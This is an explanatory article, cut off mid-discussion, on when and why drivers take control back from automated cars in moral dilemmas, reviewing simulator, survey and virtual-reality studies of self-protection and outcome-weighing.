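# Taking back control from an automated car in a moral dilemma: what people choose and why

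## What a takeover is, and when it becomes a moral choice

Many automated cars steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a journey while a person stays in the driver's seat, able to resume control. Resuming control, whether by braking, steering or switching the mode, is called a takeover. Most takeovers happen for mundane reasons, such as the motorway ending or snow starting to fall. Psychologists and engineers also study rare takeovers in moral dilemmas, which in this field are situations where every available action, including leaving the car in control, harms someone.

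Experimenters put people into scenes like the following in driving simulators and record what they do. A car is driving itself along a two-lane street at 50 km/h while the person behind the wheel reads a message. The brakes fail. The car sounds an alarm and shows on its display that it will stay in its lane, where a pedestrian is crossing about 55 metres, or four seconds, ahead. Another pedestrian is standing in the other lane. The driver can let the car continue on its announced path, the course it will follow if nobody intervenes, or grab the wheel and steer at the second pedestrian.

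### Who drives, who watches and who must respond

The usual classification of driving automation runs from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car does. The levels that matter for takeovers are 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the car may steer and brake for long stretches, but the human is still legally the driver and must watch the traffic throughout. BMW's Highway Assistant, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must still monitor the road, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). At Level 3 the car drives and monitors the road itself under set conditions, such as on an approved stretch of motorway, and the human must resume control when the car asks. The industry calls this "eyes-off, mind-on", according to China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to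 city streets* (2026). At Level 4 nobody needs to supervise as long as the car stays within its set conditions. Some cars built for driverless use leave passengers no way to intervene. Tesla's Cybercab, which went on sale to selected customers in November 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, as Daily Sabah's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers' for $29,990* reported, so its passengers will never face the choice in the scene above.

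Level 3 is an awkward middle level because the driver may be allowed to watch a film one moment and have to take the wheel the next. Level 3 cars are also hard to buy. Heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that Mercedes-Benz introduced a Level 3 option for motorways in 2022 (up to 95 km/h after an upgrade) and BMW followed in March 2024 (up to 60 km/h), but that both dropped it from their refreshed luxury saloons in 2026 for lack of demand. Mercedes had the only such system for personal cars in the United States, and Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported its withdrawal in January 2026. Mercedes is working on a successor but has not given a date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

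In December 2025, China approved two Level 3 models for set roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h and in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. As of February 2026, private buyers could not purchase either car but could book a ride in one (People's Daily, *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*). Volkswagen has a Chinese permit for road tests only and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). So very few participants in takeover experiments can have owned a Level 3 car.

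How long does such a car give its driver? The international rule for automated lane-keeping systems is UN Regulation 157, whose text the car-industry data service MarkLines reproduces. Under it the driver can override the system at any time, asked or unasked, and the car must be able to stop by itself if the driver fails to answer a takeover request. The regulation sets the minimum wait at ten seconds: the car may not begin its stopping manoeuvre any earlier, unless a severe failure forces it to act at once. Mercedes gave its drivers ten seconds on the road too, as Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, records. (Who answers in law for a crash during those seconds is a separate matter.)

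Ten seconds suits trouble that the car can detect from afar, such as roadworks or the end of the motorway. Liang distinguishes these planned requests from sudden hazards, such as an obstacle entering the lane, where the driver has far less time and the car needs an automated fallback. The scene with the failed brakes is a sudden hazard, and about as severe a failure as a car can have, so the driver would have far less than the regulation's ten seconds to choose between two pedestrians.

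The driver's right to override the car matters more to the moral question than whether the car requests a takeover. When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver has a duty to respond, so taking the wheel may show only obedience. When the car announces its path without requesting a takeover, the driver is free to leave it alone. A takeover becomes a moral choice when the driver has that freedom, knows that both courses will hurt somebody, and has enough time to form a preference between them, which is the hardest condition to meet.

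### A takeover, step by step

A driver who has been looking elsewhere has to notice the signal, look at the road, understand the scene, decide what to do and act. These steps overlap, and researchers can observe only some of them directly. An eye tracker records when the driver first looks away from the phone and first looks at the road, and a sensor in the steering wheel records when the driver's hands touch it. Researchers infer understanding and deciding from the time between looking and acting.

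Takeover time is the interval from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first control input. A common convention counts an input only when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10 per cent of its travel, because smaller movements may be accidental or may only steady the car. Some studies end the interval earlier, when the hands reach the wheel. The choice of endpoint matters because the time drivers need to get their hands back seems to vary little between scenarios, so any weighing of victims would have to show up later, between touching the wheel and turning it.

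Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They draw on a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 520 cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The study means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the average is not very reliable by itself. Field tests by four manufacturers gave shorter times, with company means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Within studies, a fair number of drivers usually need much longer than the mean. Busy traffic also slows people down. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one.

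The time budget is the time between the request or hazard and the impact or system limit. Seven seconds is common in experiments, and researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. When Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the recommended budgets, about six seconds remained on average to carry out the manoeuvre. In the scene with the failed brakes, a driver with average reactions would have a little over one second.

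Much of this research goes back to *Take over!*, a 2013 simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and BMW. BMW employees rode in an automated car at 120 km/h while doing a distracting visual task. The car in front then swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, and at the same moment the automation asked them to take over, either five or seven seconds before they would reach the crash. The middle lane was free. A separate group encountered the same crash while driving manually.

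People with less time reacted sooner. The five-second group first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 seconds in the seven-second group. The researchers judged that the five-second group also reacted worse, because they checked mirrors and blind spots less often and braked more, and three of them stopped dead or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. But the groups were small, with 15 and 13 people, and they did not differ significantly in how harshly they manoeuvred, as measured by the car's acceleration. The difference between automated and manual driving was clearer. Drivers who had just been using the tablet manoeuvred about two to three times as harshly as those who had been driving all along.

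Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, in which mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had more time, up to a budget of 11 seconds. A slower takeover is therefore weak evidence that a driver was agonising over the victims, unless the takeovers being compared had the same budget.

### Whether, when and which way

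The Munich scenario had a right answer because the middle lane was empty. In a moral dilemma there is none, so besides asking how well people take over, we have to ask whether they take over at all, when they do, and which way they then steer. Studies often merge these questions.

Suppose 100 drivers meet the scene with the failed brakes. Forty leave the car alone. Of the 60 who take the wheel, 20 steer into the other lane, which is an outcome-changing takeover, and 40 hold the lane that the car had already chosen, a same-path takeover. The car then hits the pedestrian on its announced path in 80 of the 100 runs. A researcher who records only the victims will conclude that four drivers in five accepted the car's choice. A colleague who records only hands on the wheel will conclude that most drivers rejected the automation. Both have counted correctly. (The numbers are invented, but the trap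 is real.)

People who never take over have no takeover time, so the average covers only those who acted before the impact. If drivers have four seconds to act, someone who needed five looks the same in the data as someone who decided to leave the car alone. Some drivers are much slower than most in ordinary takeovers, so experiments with short time limits probably include people who ran out of time, and it would be a mistake to count them as people who trusted the car.

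Few studies measure takeovers directly. In many others, the participant drives by hand from the start, so these studies show which way people steer in a dilemma but not whether they would have interrupted a machine. Surveys about how manufacturers should program cars are even less direct, because respondents choose a policy for everyone's car and do not drive. Both kinds of study provide only indirect evidence about takeovers. Even in studies that measure takeovers directly, it is unclear how well responses to a simulated pedestrian predict responses to a real one.

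### Equal and unequal harms

A dilemma is symmetric when its two outcomes are equally bad by the measure the study uses. If the measure is the number of victims, a dilemma with one pedestrian in each lane is symmetric. It becomes asymmetric if there are three pedestrians on the announced path and one in the other lane. A dilemma with an adult in one lane and a child in the other is symmetric by number of victims, but asymmetric in a study that first asked people to rate how bad each death would be.

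The utilitarian choice is the one that harms the fewest people or does the least total harm. These two standards usually lead to the same choice, but not always. If the car will either kill one person or bruise two, hitting the two does less total harm but harms more people. In a symmetric dilemma, neither course is better by utilitarian standards, so someone who takes the wheel and steers into the other lane either has some other reason for doing so or has none.

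Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm that results from not acting to equal or smaller harm that results from acting. An automated car makes the distinction unusually clear, because leaving the wheel alone is an omission and seizing it is an act. When a person is already steering, holding the lane is much less obviously "doing nothing". If the harm on the announced path is *a* and the harm on the other path is *b*, a pure utilitarian changes the outcome whenever *a* is greater than *b*. A person with an omission bias changes it only when *a* exceeds *b* by some margin, and a larger margin means a stronger bias.

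Utilitarianism and omission bias therefore predict the same choice in many trials. If the car is already heading for the smaller harm, both a utilitarian and someone reluctant to act would leave it alone, so these trials can't show which motive was at work. The predictions differ only when the car is heading for the larger harm. Even then, a small omission bias can go undetected if the difference in harm is large. With five people on the announced path and one on the other, a driver who is slightly reluctant to act would probably still take over. Neither idea explains same-path takeovers well, because the driver acts without changing who is harmed.

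Researchers have four main explanations for what people do. People may take over to protect themselves when the car's announced path puts their lives at risk. They may compare the two outcomes and step in when the car is heading for the worse one. They may react by reflex, braking hard or swerving away from whatever is straight ahead, because a few seconds gives them little time to choose. Or they may leave the car in control so that the death is the car's or its maker's doing rather than their own.

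## The view that people take over to protect themselves

According to the self-protection view, people in moral dilemmas take over from an automated car mainly to protect themselves. They would, on this view, intervene when the car puts them in danger but not when it puts someone else in danger. For example, someone whose car announces that it is about to drive off a cliff would probably grab the wheel. Most people value their own lives above the lives of strangers, and few would buy a car knowing that it might kill them to save someone in the road.

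There are several good reasons to hold this view. Protecting oneself requires no comparison of victims, so a driver could do it in the second or so that may be available. The view also explains why someone who trusts the car's sensors and brakes might still override it, since a car that works perfectly might sacrifice its driver. And it fits what people want as customers. Kallioinen and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, cite work by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that endanger the fewest lives, even when that puts the occupants in danger, but preferred to buy cars that protect occupants.

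If drivers take over to protect themselves, they should do so far more often when the car's announced path threatens them, and they should then steer out of danger. It is hard to explain on this view why a driver would take the wheel and still go off the cliff.

### A cliff, a crowd and three possible answers

Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, put the choice to 500 students from five universities in Seoul, 250 in a video survey and 250 in a text survey. The participants did not drive, so every "takeover" in this study is a stated intention.

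The video group watched a simulated car drive itself along a mountain course at up to 100 km/h. The course had four forks, and at each one a voice warned which side led to a cliff and announced which road the car would follow. Participants first watched three training videos. In the last one, rocks blocked the safe road and the car went off the cliff as announced, so they knew to take such announcements seriously. In the test video, a group of pedestrians blocked the safe road, the voice announced the cliff road, and the video stopped just before the fork. The text group read a description of the same situation, with more than five people on the road.

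Ju and Kim told all participants that braking could not stop the car in time. They then offered three answers: rely on the car, take over and go left (the driver lives and the pedestrians die), or take over and go right (the driver dies and the pedestrians live). Next they asked participants to suppose that the car had announced the left road instead, and offered the same answers. This let Ju and Kim distinguish takeovers that kept to the car's announced road from takeovers that changed who would die.

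The main result favours the self-protection view. When the car would sacrifice the driver, 88.2% of participants chose to take over, compared with 59.4% when it would sacrifice the pedestrians. But Ju and Kim also looked at the participants who wanted the road that the car had already chosen. Of these, 77.4% still took over when the road led off the cliff, compared with 34.3% when it led into the pedestrians. Self-protection does not easily explain why the 77.4% took over, because they preferred the road that would sacrifice them.

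With the car heading for the cliff, 59 of the 500 people relied on it and 441 took over. Ju and Kim count everyone who relied on the car as wanting its path. If 77.4% of the people who wanted the cliff road took over, the 59 who didn't must be the other 22.6%, which means 261 people wanted that road. Of these, 202 took over, and the remaining 239 takeovers were by people saving themselves. In the other case, 203 people relied on the car, and the same calculation gives 106 takeovers that kept the car's path and 191 that changed the outcome. The totals match Ju and Kim's table of driving preferences, which lists 59 and 441 people in one case and 203 and 297 in the other.

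| Answer | Car heading for the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the car | 59 (11.8%) | 203 (40.6%) |
| Same-path takeover | 202 (40.4%) | 106 (21.2%) |
| Outcome-changing takeover | 239 (47.8%) | 191 (38.2%) |
| All takeovers | 441 (88.2%) | 297 (59.4%) |

144 more participants took over when their own lives were at stake, a difference of almost 29 percentage points between the two cases. But 96 of those extra takeovers did not change who the victim was, and the rate of takeovers that did change the outcome differed by less than 10 percentage points.

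In Ju and Kim's text survey, 129 people would have taken over to save themselves and 84 to save the pedestrians. In the video survey, where students watched the car approach the fork, the figures were 110 and 107, so saving oneself was barely more common than sacrificing oneself. Ju and Kim recruited the two groups separately, so the difference between the surveys may come from the people rather than the medium. The published test statistics determine these counts, which fit the totals in the table and reproduce both chi-square values, 56.183 and 49.328, to the third decimal.

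The car's announced path also affected what people chose. When the car was heading for the cliff, 261 people accepted their own deaths, but only 191 chose to die when it was heading for the pedestrians. If everyone had a fixed opinion about who should die, the 239 people who changed the outcome in the first case and the 191 who changed it in the second would add up to 500. They add up to 430, so at least 70 people must have left the car on its path both times.

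### Saving yourself or owning the decision

Ju and Kim conclude that self-preservation makes people take over regardless of what the car is going to do, and that once people feel safe, many delegate responsibility to the car. This fits the 239 people who steered away from the cliff and the 203 who left the car alone when it was going to save them. Self-protection therefore accounts for a large share of the answers, and this study does not justify rejecting it as an explanation.

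This view doesn't account for the 202 people who took over and drove off the cliff. A defender could reply that fear makes people reach for the wheel before they have settled on a direction, or that they hope to find a way out that the car hasn't detected. This would be reasonable in a real car, where a driver might scrape along the rocks or brake harder than the software would. But these participants were sitting at a computer with no time limit, and the answer they picked stated the direction. Some of them may not have believed that braking was useless. To find out, Ju and Kim would have needed a fourth answer, such as taking over and trying something else.

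People may instead take over because they want a grave decision to be their own. If I am going to die so that a group of strangers can live, I might well prefer to choose that myself than have the car kill me. Two other results fit this idea. About nine in ten of Ju and Kim's participants said that a car they might buy should give control to the driver in an emergency. Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* reports a Korean virtual-reality experiment with 48 people in which one of three options killed the driver. Participants trusted a system more, and were more willing to buy it, when the user kept the final decision.

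Wanting to own the decision can't fully explain why people take over either, because it should apply just as much to those who would rather hit the pedestrians. Only about a third of them took control to do so, while over three quarters of those who accepted going off the cliff wanted to steer there themselves. People seem much more willing to own a decision to sacrifice themselves than a decision to kill others.

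Another answer in the survey supports the same conclusion. Ju and Kim asked whether a car should always prioritise its driver's safety or sacrifice the driver if that would save many pedestrians. About 70% chose the driver's safety, but only 48% said they would take the wheel and steer into the pedestrians to save themselves. So a fair number of people want the car to protect them but would not steer into pedestrians themselves.

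The wording of the questions is another possible explanation. The question about the cliff described what would happen on each road, but in the video survey it did not repeat which road the car would take. Someone who had decided on the right-hand road may have ticked the answer that named it. The follow-up question stated that the car's path would save the driver and kill the pedestrians, so the result of leaving the car alone was clear. This difference could have inflated the 202 relative to the 106. Ownership fits the same-path takeovers better than pure self-protection does, but it remains a guess about motive because Ju and Kim did not ask the participants for their reasons.

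### Sex, age and the kind of car people want

As Ju and Kim expected, personal characteristics mattered less than the announced path. In the video survey, women and younger participants relied on the car more often when it was heading for the cliff (p = 0.046 for sex and 0.013 for age). Neither difference appeared in the text survey or when the car was heading for the pedestrians. Annual driving distance made no significant difference.

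These effects are weak evidence. Ju and Kim tested four characteristics in two surveys and two situations, which makes 16 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about one "significant" result. Participants in the video survey were all between 18 and 34, so "younger" there means younger within that range. The figures for driving licences appear to contain a copying error, because Ju and Kim give the same statistic for licences as for sex in the video survey but call only the result for sex significant. They suggest that stronger emotions might explain why women relied on the car more, but they did not measure emotions.

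The kind of car people wanted was a better predictor of whether they took over. When the car was about to hit the pedestrians, 182 of the 203 people who relied on it (90%) wanted cars to prioritise the driver, compared with 167 of the 297 who took over (56%). Few people in either group wanted cars to keep control in emergencies, but those who relied on the car were more likely to (15%, compared with 5% of those who took over).

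When the car was heading for the cliff, the pattern was reversed, at least in the text survey. Half of those who relied on the car wanted cars to prioritise the driver, against 76% of those who took over. (Ju and Kim describe this result the other way round in their prose, but their table is clear.) So people who wanted cars to prioritise the driver tended to leave the car alone when it was protecting them and to take over when it wasn't, as we would expect if people take over to protect themselves. Opinions about whether the driver or the car should answer for an accident were not significantly linked to takeovers in either situation.

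### What a survey of students can't show

The largest limitation, which Ju and Kim acknowledge, is that they did not measure takeovers. Participants could think for as long as they liked. In the test video, the pedestrians became clearly visible only about four seconds before the end, and a typical takeover in ordinary traffic experiments takes more than half that time. Some of the 441 people who said they would take over might not have managed it.

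Everyone also answered both questions on the same page and in the same order, first with the car heading for the cliff and then with it heading for the pedestrians. Someone who had just chosen to die for the pedestrians might have chosen it again to be consistent, and the second choice would have counted as an outcome-changing takeover. Ju and Kim assume that any such effect was small but didn't vary the order to check. Their main statistical tests also treat each person's two answers as if they came from different people. This hardly matters for the difference in total takeovers, which is very large, but the smaller difference in outcome-changing takeovers should be checked with a test that pairs each person's answers.

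The participants were on average 23 years old, and almost 30% had no driving licence. Nationality may matter too. In a survey about Level 3 cars, South Koreans tended to think that people should not intervene while a safety-critical automated feature was working, whereas Americans preferred to take control, according to the Open Roboethics Institute's *Public White Paper for 2017 ORI KOTI Survey* (2020). If students differ in the same way, American students might take over even more often.

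The design always puts the driver's safety in conflict with the pedestrians' safety. To separate self-protection from a general wish to be in charge, we would want the same three answers in a dilemma where the driver is safe on either road. If many people still took the wheel and followed the announced path, fear for their own lives could not be the reason.

### Self-sacrifice when people are driving

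In an earlier experiment from the same line of research, Ju, Kang and Wallraven (2019, *You or Me?*) had people drive by hand in virtual reality. Participants trained on a course where a wrong turn meant falling off a cliff. Trees then blocked the safe turn for one group, and pedestrians blocked it for another. Benvegnù, in a doctoral thesis on driving dilemmas, reports that only one participant went off the cliff to spare the three pedestrians. This result strongly favours self-protection, whereas 52% of people accepted the cliff in the later survey.

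I would not rely too heavily on this evidence. Ju and colleagues found that drivers who hit the pedestrians scored higher on psychopathy and impulsivity, a comparison that needs a reasonable number of drivers who did not hit them. Perhaps most of those drivers braked or tried to swerve around the pedestrians, which Benvegnù lists as options. The participants had also just been trained to avoid the cliff, so staying on the safe road may have been partly habit, and none of them were taking control from an automated car.

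Other virtual-reality studies differ widely on how often people sacrifice themselves. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review one study with 15 participants in which nobody did, and another with 189 in which about 70% were willing to do so to save a group of five to seven. In *Who Should We Choose to Sacrifice, Self or Pedestrian?* (2023), participants driving on a mountain road had to choose between themselves and a single pedestrian, and they still chose to sacrifice themselves more often than not, especially for a child or a woman.

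The driver's chances of survival explain part of the variation. In a 40-person experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, participants chose whether their vehicle should swerve and kill others or stay on course and harm themselves. Consistent with self-protection, they became more willing to risk their own lives as their odds of surviving improved, and the effect was already significant at a 25% chance. But even with no chance of surviving, they refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios.

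### How people would program the car

Surveys on how to program cars isolate self-protection better than takeover studies do, because researchers can keep the accident the same and change only the respondent's role in it. But these surveys don't measure takeovers, so they can show how strong the self-protective motive is, but not whether it leads anyone to intervene.

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) ran four such experiments online in Germany, with 325, 365, 312 and 388 people. They randomly assigned each respondent to the role of passenger, pedestrian or uninvolved observer. Respondents then saw sketches of a driverless car that could either hit an obstacle, killing whoever was inside, or hit whoever was on the road. Each respondent had up to 15 seconds to choose whom the car should sacrifice.

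In the first two experiments, respondents chose between saving one passenger and saving one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Respondents in the passenger's role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger and those in the pedestrian's role the most willing, with observers in between. Since the accident was identical in each role, the gap is hard to explain except as self-protection. Frank and colleagues had found a similar but smaller gap in 2019. Respondents in every role were also more likely to sacrifice the passenger when there were more pedestrians, and a majority did so to save a group, even in the passenger's role.

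The other two experiments reversed the numbers, with one pedestrian and up to ten passengers. Respondents in the pedestrian's role became more willing to be sacrificed as the number of passengers grew. But even with ten passengers, they were less willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than respondents in a passenger's role were.

Two of the experiments used mostly students, with average ages of 24 and 25, and two used an online panel with average ages of 49 and 48. When five or ten lives were at stake on one side, the gap between passengers and pedestrians shrank considerably among the students but barely shrank in the older panel. Mayer and colleagues did not test this difference between the samples, and it could have several causes. Still, it is a reason to be careful with Ju and Kim's results. Students may be unusually ready to give up their lives for a crowd, in which case a survey of older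 drivers would find more people steering away from the cliff.

In a fifth experiment, Mayer and colleagues tested whether respondents were exaggerating their selflessness. All 1,380 participants took the role of a pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. Some were asked directly whether the car should sacrifice the passengers to save the pedestrian. Others saw this as a statement paired with one about their birth month, and reported only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. This hid each person's opinion, but the researchers could use birth statistics to estimate how many in the group favored the sacrifice. The share was 41.0% among those asked directly and an estimated 40.1% among those asked indirectly, so the majority who opposed killing the passengers were apparently sincere.

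### When death is only a risk

In a real crash the driver may well survive, especially in a modern car that hits a wall. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) therefore replaced certain death with a percentage chance of serious injury, including death. American respondents programmed a car either to swerve into a tunnel wall, putting the driver at risk, or to continue towards five pedestrians. They believed three other owners were programming cars at the same time, but a computer script simulated those owners.

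In the first experiment, with 94 people, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk of serious injury, which varied from 10% to 90%. Swerving endangered the driver instead of five pedestrians, so it reduced the expected number of serious injuries from 0.5 to 0.1 at a 10% risk and from 4.5 to 0.9 at 90%. Respondents swerved less often as the risk rose, even though someone who cared only about total harm would have had more reason to swerve. This suggests that they gave more weight to their own danger than to an equal danger to each pedestrian.

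De Melo and colleagues varied the driver's risk and the pedestrians' risk separately with 276 new respondents. People were more willing to risk the driver when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high, and the driver's risk had the somewhat larger effect. When the driver's risk was 10%, respondents tended to swerve regardless of the pedestrians' risk.

In a third experiment, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should swerve. Their threshold rose with the risk to the driver but on average stayed below it. Because there were five pedestrians, a threshold below the driver's risk can still favor the driver. If the driver has a 50% risk, a person who counted all injuries equally would swerve once each pedestrian's risk exceeded 10%, because five risks of 10% add up to half an expected injury, the same as the driver's 50% risk.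 Anyone whose threshold lies between 10% and 50% gives their own safety extra weight, but would still swerve if each pedestrian faced the same risk as they did.

In the last experiment, the driver's risk of serious injury was always 90%. De Melo and colleagues told some of the 200 respondents that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall when the pedestrians were in danger too, and told others that only a minority had. Respondents who believed that others were willing to take the risk chose the wall more often themselves, so even at this level of risk, self-protection depended partly on what people expected others to do.

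## The view that people weigh the two outcomes, and what symmetry changes

Self-protection can explain takeovers only by drivers who are in danger. In the scene with the failed brakes, the driver is safe on either path, and only the two pedestrians are at risk. If people weigh the outcomes, the driver compares the harm on the announced path with the harm on the other path and takes over when the car is heading for the worse one. Drivers can also include a threat to themselves in this comparison, as one more harm with extra weight. This is roughly how people set their thresholds in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues.

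The view that people weigh the two outcomes has a lot in its favour. It applies whether or not the driver is in danger, and it predicts which way people steer as well as whether they take over. It fits the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, in which people grew more willing to sacrifice the passenger as the number of pedestrians rose. If the view is right, choosing between two strangers should be harder than choosing between five people and one, so drivers should be slower and less consistent in a symmetric dilemma. If drivers instead simply dodge whatever is straight ahead, it shouldn't matter who is standing there.

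### A spread of values for every victim

The most precise version of the view is Psychological Value Theory, which goes back to work by the psychologists Cohen and Ahn in 2016 and covers moral dilemmas in general, not only those in cars. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) presents it as a theory of ordinary preference, in which people deciding whom to save pick whichever option seems more valuable, as they would when choosing between two purchases. A person's "psychological value" is how important, worthwhile or useful that person seems to whoever is judging.

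Such impressions are noisy. People asked twice how much a stranger's life matters to them may well give two different answers, so the theory assigns each potential victim a spread of values instead of a single number. The more two spreads overlap, the more often the favoured person changes from one impression to the next.

Cohen and colleagues measured these values by asking people to rate various lives against a chimpanzee, whose value they fixed at 1,000. Moran (2024), in *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, lists some of the results. The median rating was 15,000 for a soldier, 10,000 for an orphan or a police officer, 5,000 for a judge and 3,000 for a celebrity. For a terrorist, a rapist or a paedophile it was zero. The middle half of the ratings ran from 1,000 to 10,000 for the judge and from 2,000 to 85,000 for the police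 officer, so those two overlap considerably. The terrorist's middle half ended at 100 and the soldier's began at 6,000. (These spreads show disagreement between people, whereas the theory is about variation within one person's judgement, so they are only a rough stand-in.)

The value of a group rises less than proportionally with its size. The theory is still utilitarian in spirit, since people pick the outcome they value most, but they decide for themselves how much each outcome is worth.

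### Why equal victims should slow the choice

The theory derives response times from values using an evidence-accumulation model, in which support for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold. In a simplified version, a driver repeatedly draws one impression of each pedestrian, notes which seems more valuable, and decides once one pedestrian leads by five comparisons. The lead grows steadily if one pedestrian is clearly more valuable, but it wanders back and forth if the two are equally valuable, because each comparison is then equally likely to favor either one.

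Let *p* be the chance that a comparison favours the more valuable pedestrian, *k* the lead the driver requires, and *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. The driver decides to save the more valuable pedestrian with probability 1/(1 + *r*^*k*). The average number of comparisons is *k*/(2*p* − 1) × (1 − *r*^*k*)/(1 + *r*^*k*), or *k*² when *p* is one half. A required lead of five gives these results:

| Comparisons favouring the more valuable pedestrian | Average number needed | Saves the more valuable pedestrian | Undecided after 12 comparisons |
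|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal value) | 25 | no difference in value | 71% |
| 60% | 19 | 88% | 61% |
| 70% | 12 | 99% | 38% |
| 90% | 6 | almost always | 2% |

The required lead is invented, but for any lead greater than one, the choice is slowest and least predictable when the victims are equal. The last column matters most for takeovers, because drivers who are still undecided when the car reaches the pedestrians may be recorded as having let it carry on. If the car arrives after 12 comparisons, about seven in ten drivers facing equal victims will still be undecided.

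The model can also include bias. If the driver starts two comparisons ahead in favour of staying in lane, then with equal victims the driver will decide to stay 70% of the time and need 21 comparisons on average instead of 25. Quinlan and Cohen use this kind of bias to explain why many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one, but far fewer would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. They think that a single weighing process is enough to explain the difference, and that the thought of pushing someone biases it towards inaction. A popular alternative explanation is that emotion and reasoning compete, and that pushing someone sets off the emotion. In Quinlan and Cohen's model, omission bias would also give inaction a head start.

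Quinlan and Cohen report that the model accounts for over 90% of the variance in people's choices and decision times, across several cultures and kinds of scenario. *Why Moral Judgments Change* applies it to trolley-like dilemmas and aims to predict both how people respond and how quickly. Cohen helped to create the theory, so support from a different model is useful. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* adapts a method from ability testing, in which dilemmas differ in how difficult they make it to give a utilitarian answer and people differ in how inclined they are to give one. In its analysis of five existing data sets, people took longest to respond when their inclination matched the dilemma's difficulty, so that they were pulled equally towards both answers.

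But a driver, unlike a person answering a written dilemma, must notice the danger and take control of the car as well as choose. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, built an evidence-accumulation model of ordinary takeovers, with no moral choice, using simulator data with time budgets of 3, 6 and 9 seconds. The model predicts when drivers take over and whether they begin by braking or steering. Part of the evidence is how large the vehicle ahead looms in the driver's view. The threshold for acting falls as time passes, so drivers will eventually act on weaker evidence.

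A falling threshold would cut short the long deliberation over equal victims, which would shrink the delay that symmetry should cause. Looming is a more serious problem, because a pedestrian 20 metres ahead looms just as large whether she is a judge or a terrorist. If drivers take over once they have enough evidence that a crash is coming, the time of their first input may be unrelated to how they weighed the victims.

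### Judges and terrorists on a simulated street

Moran's study, a master's thesis in computer science at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, tests the theory on actual takeovers. Cohen sat on the thesis committee and advised on the design. The 36 participants, 19 of them over 32, sat in a racing chair with a steering wheel, pedals and a single screen showing the CARLA driving simulator. They practised driving by hand and taking over, then each did 12 test trials.

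In every trial the participant switched on the automation, which drove the car along a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). When the car was 35 metres away, two pedestrians began to cross, one from each side, and a label appeared above each of them. Moran used nine labels and sorted them by their ratings into three bands: paedophile, terrorist and rapist at the bottom; celebrity, billionaire and judge in the middle; police officer, orphan and soldier at the top. The value gap was 0 if both pedestrians came from the same band, 1 or −1 if they came from neighbouring bands, and 2 or −2 if one came from the top and the other from the bottom. A positive gap means the pedestrian on the left came from the higher band. The scenarios were split evenly between starting in the right-hand and left-hand lanes, and between a straight street and a left-hand bend.

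Participants could take over by pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down or by turning the steering wheel against its resistance for a tenth of a second. Moran halved the strength of the brake because a driver who could stop in time would not have to choose whom to hit. The car issued no takeover request, but participants knew that emergencies would occur. Moran had asked them to take over only when an emergency was imminent and to wait until they could see the labels.

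A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 35 metres in 2.3 seconds. The simulation ran slower than real time, at about 16 frames per second instead of 20, so participants had about 2.9 seconds. That is slightly more than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the review by Liang and colleagues. The manufacturers' field tests in the same review average 1.14 seconds, and a driver that quick would have about 1.8 seconds left to read two labels, choose and steer.

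Many participants realized that braking early might save everybody, and braked early despite their instructions. Moran therefore dropped all trials with a reaction time under 0.4 seconds, which left 366 of the 431 recorded. The statistical tests of reaction time and choice cover 325 trials, judging by their degrees of freedom.

The theory predicted that drivers would react slowest when the two pedestrians were equally valued and fastest when choosing between the top and bottom bands, but the size of the gap in value had no detectable effect on reaction time (F(2, 322) = 0.07, p = 0.935). Chance alone tends to produce an F value near 1, so the three averages were unusually close together. However, the test did not compare each driver's reaction times with that same driver's other times, so stable differences between quick and slow drivers could have hidden a small delay.

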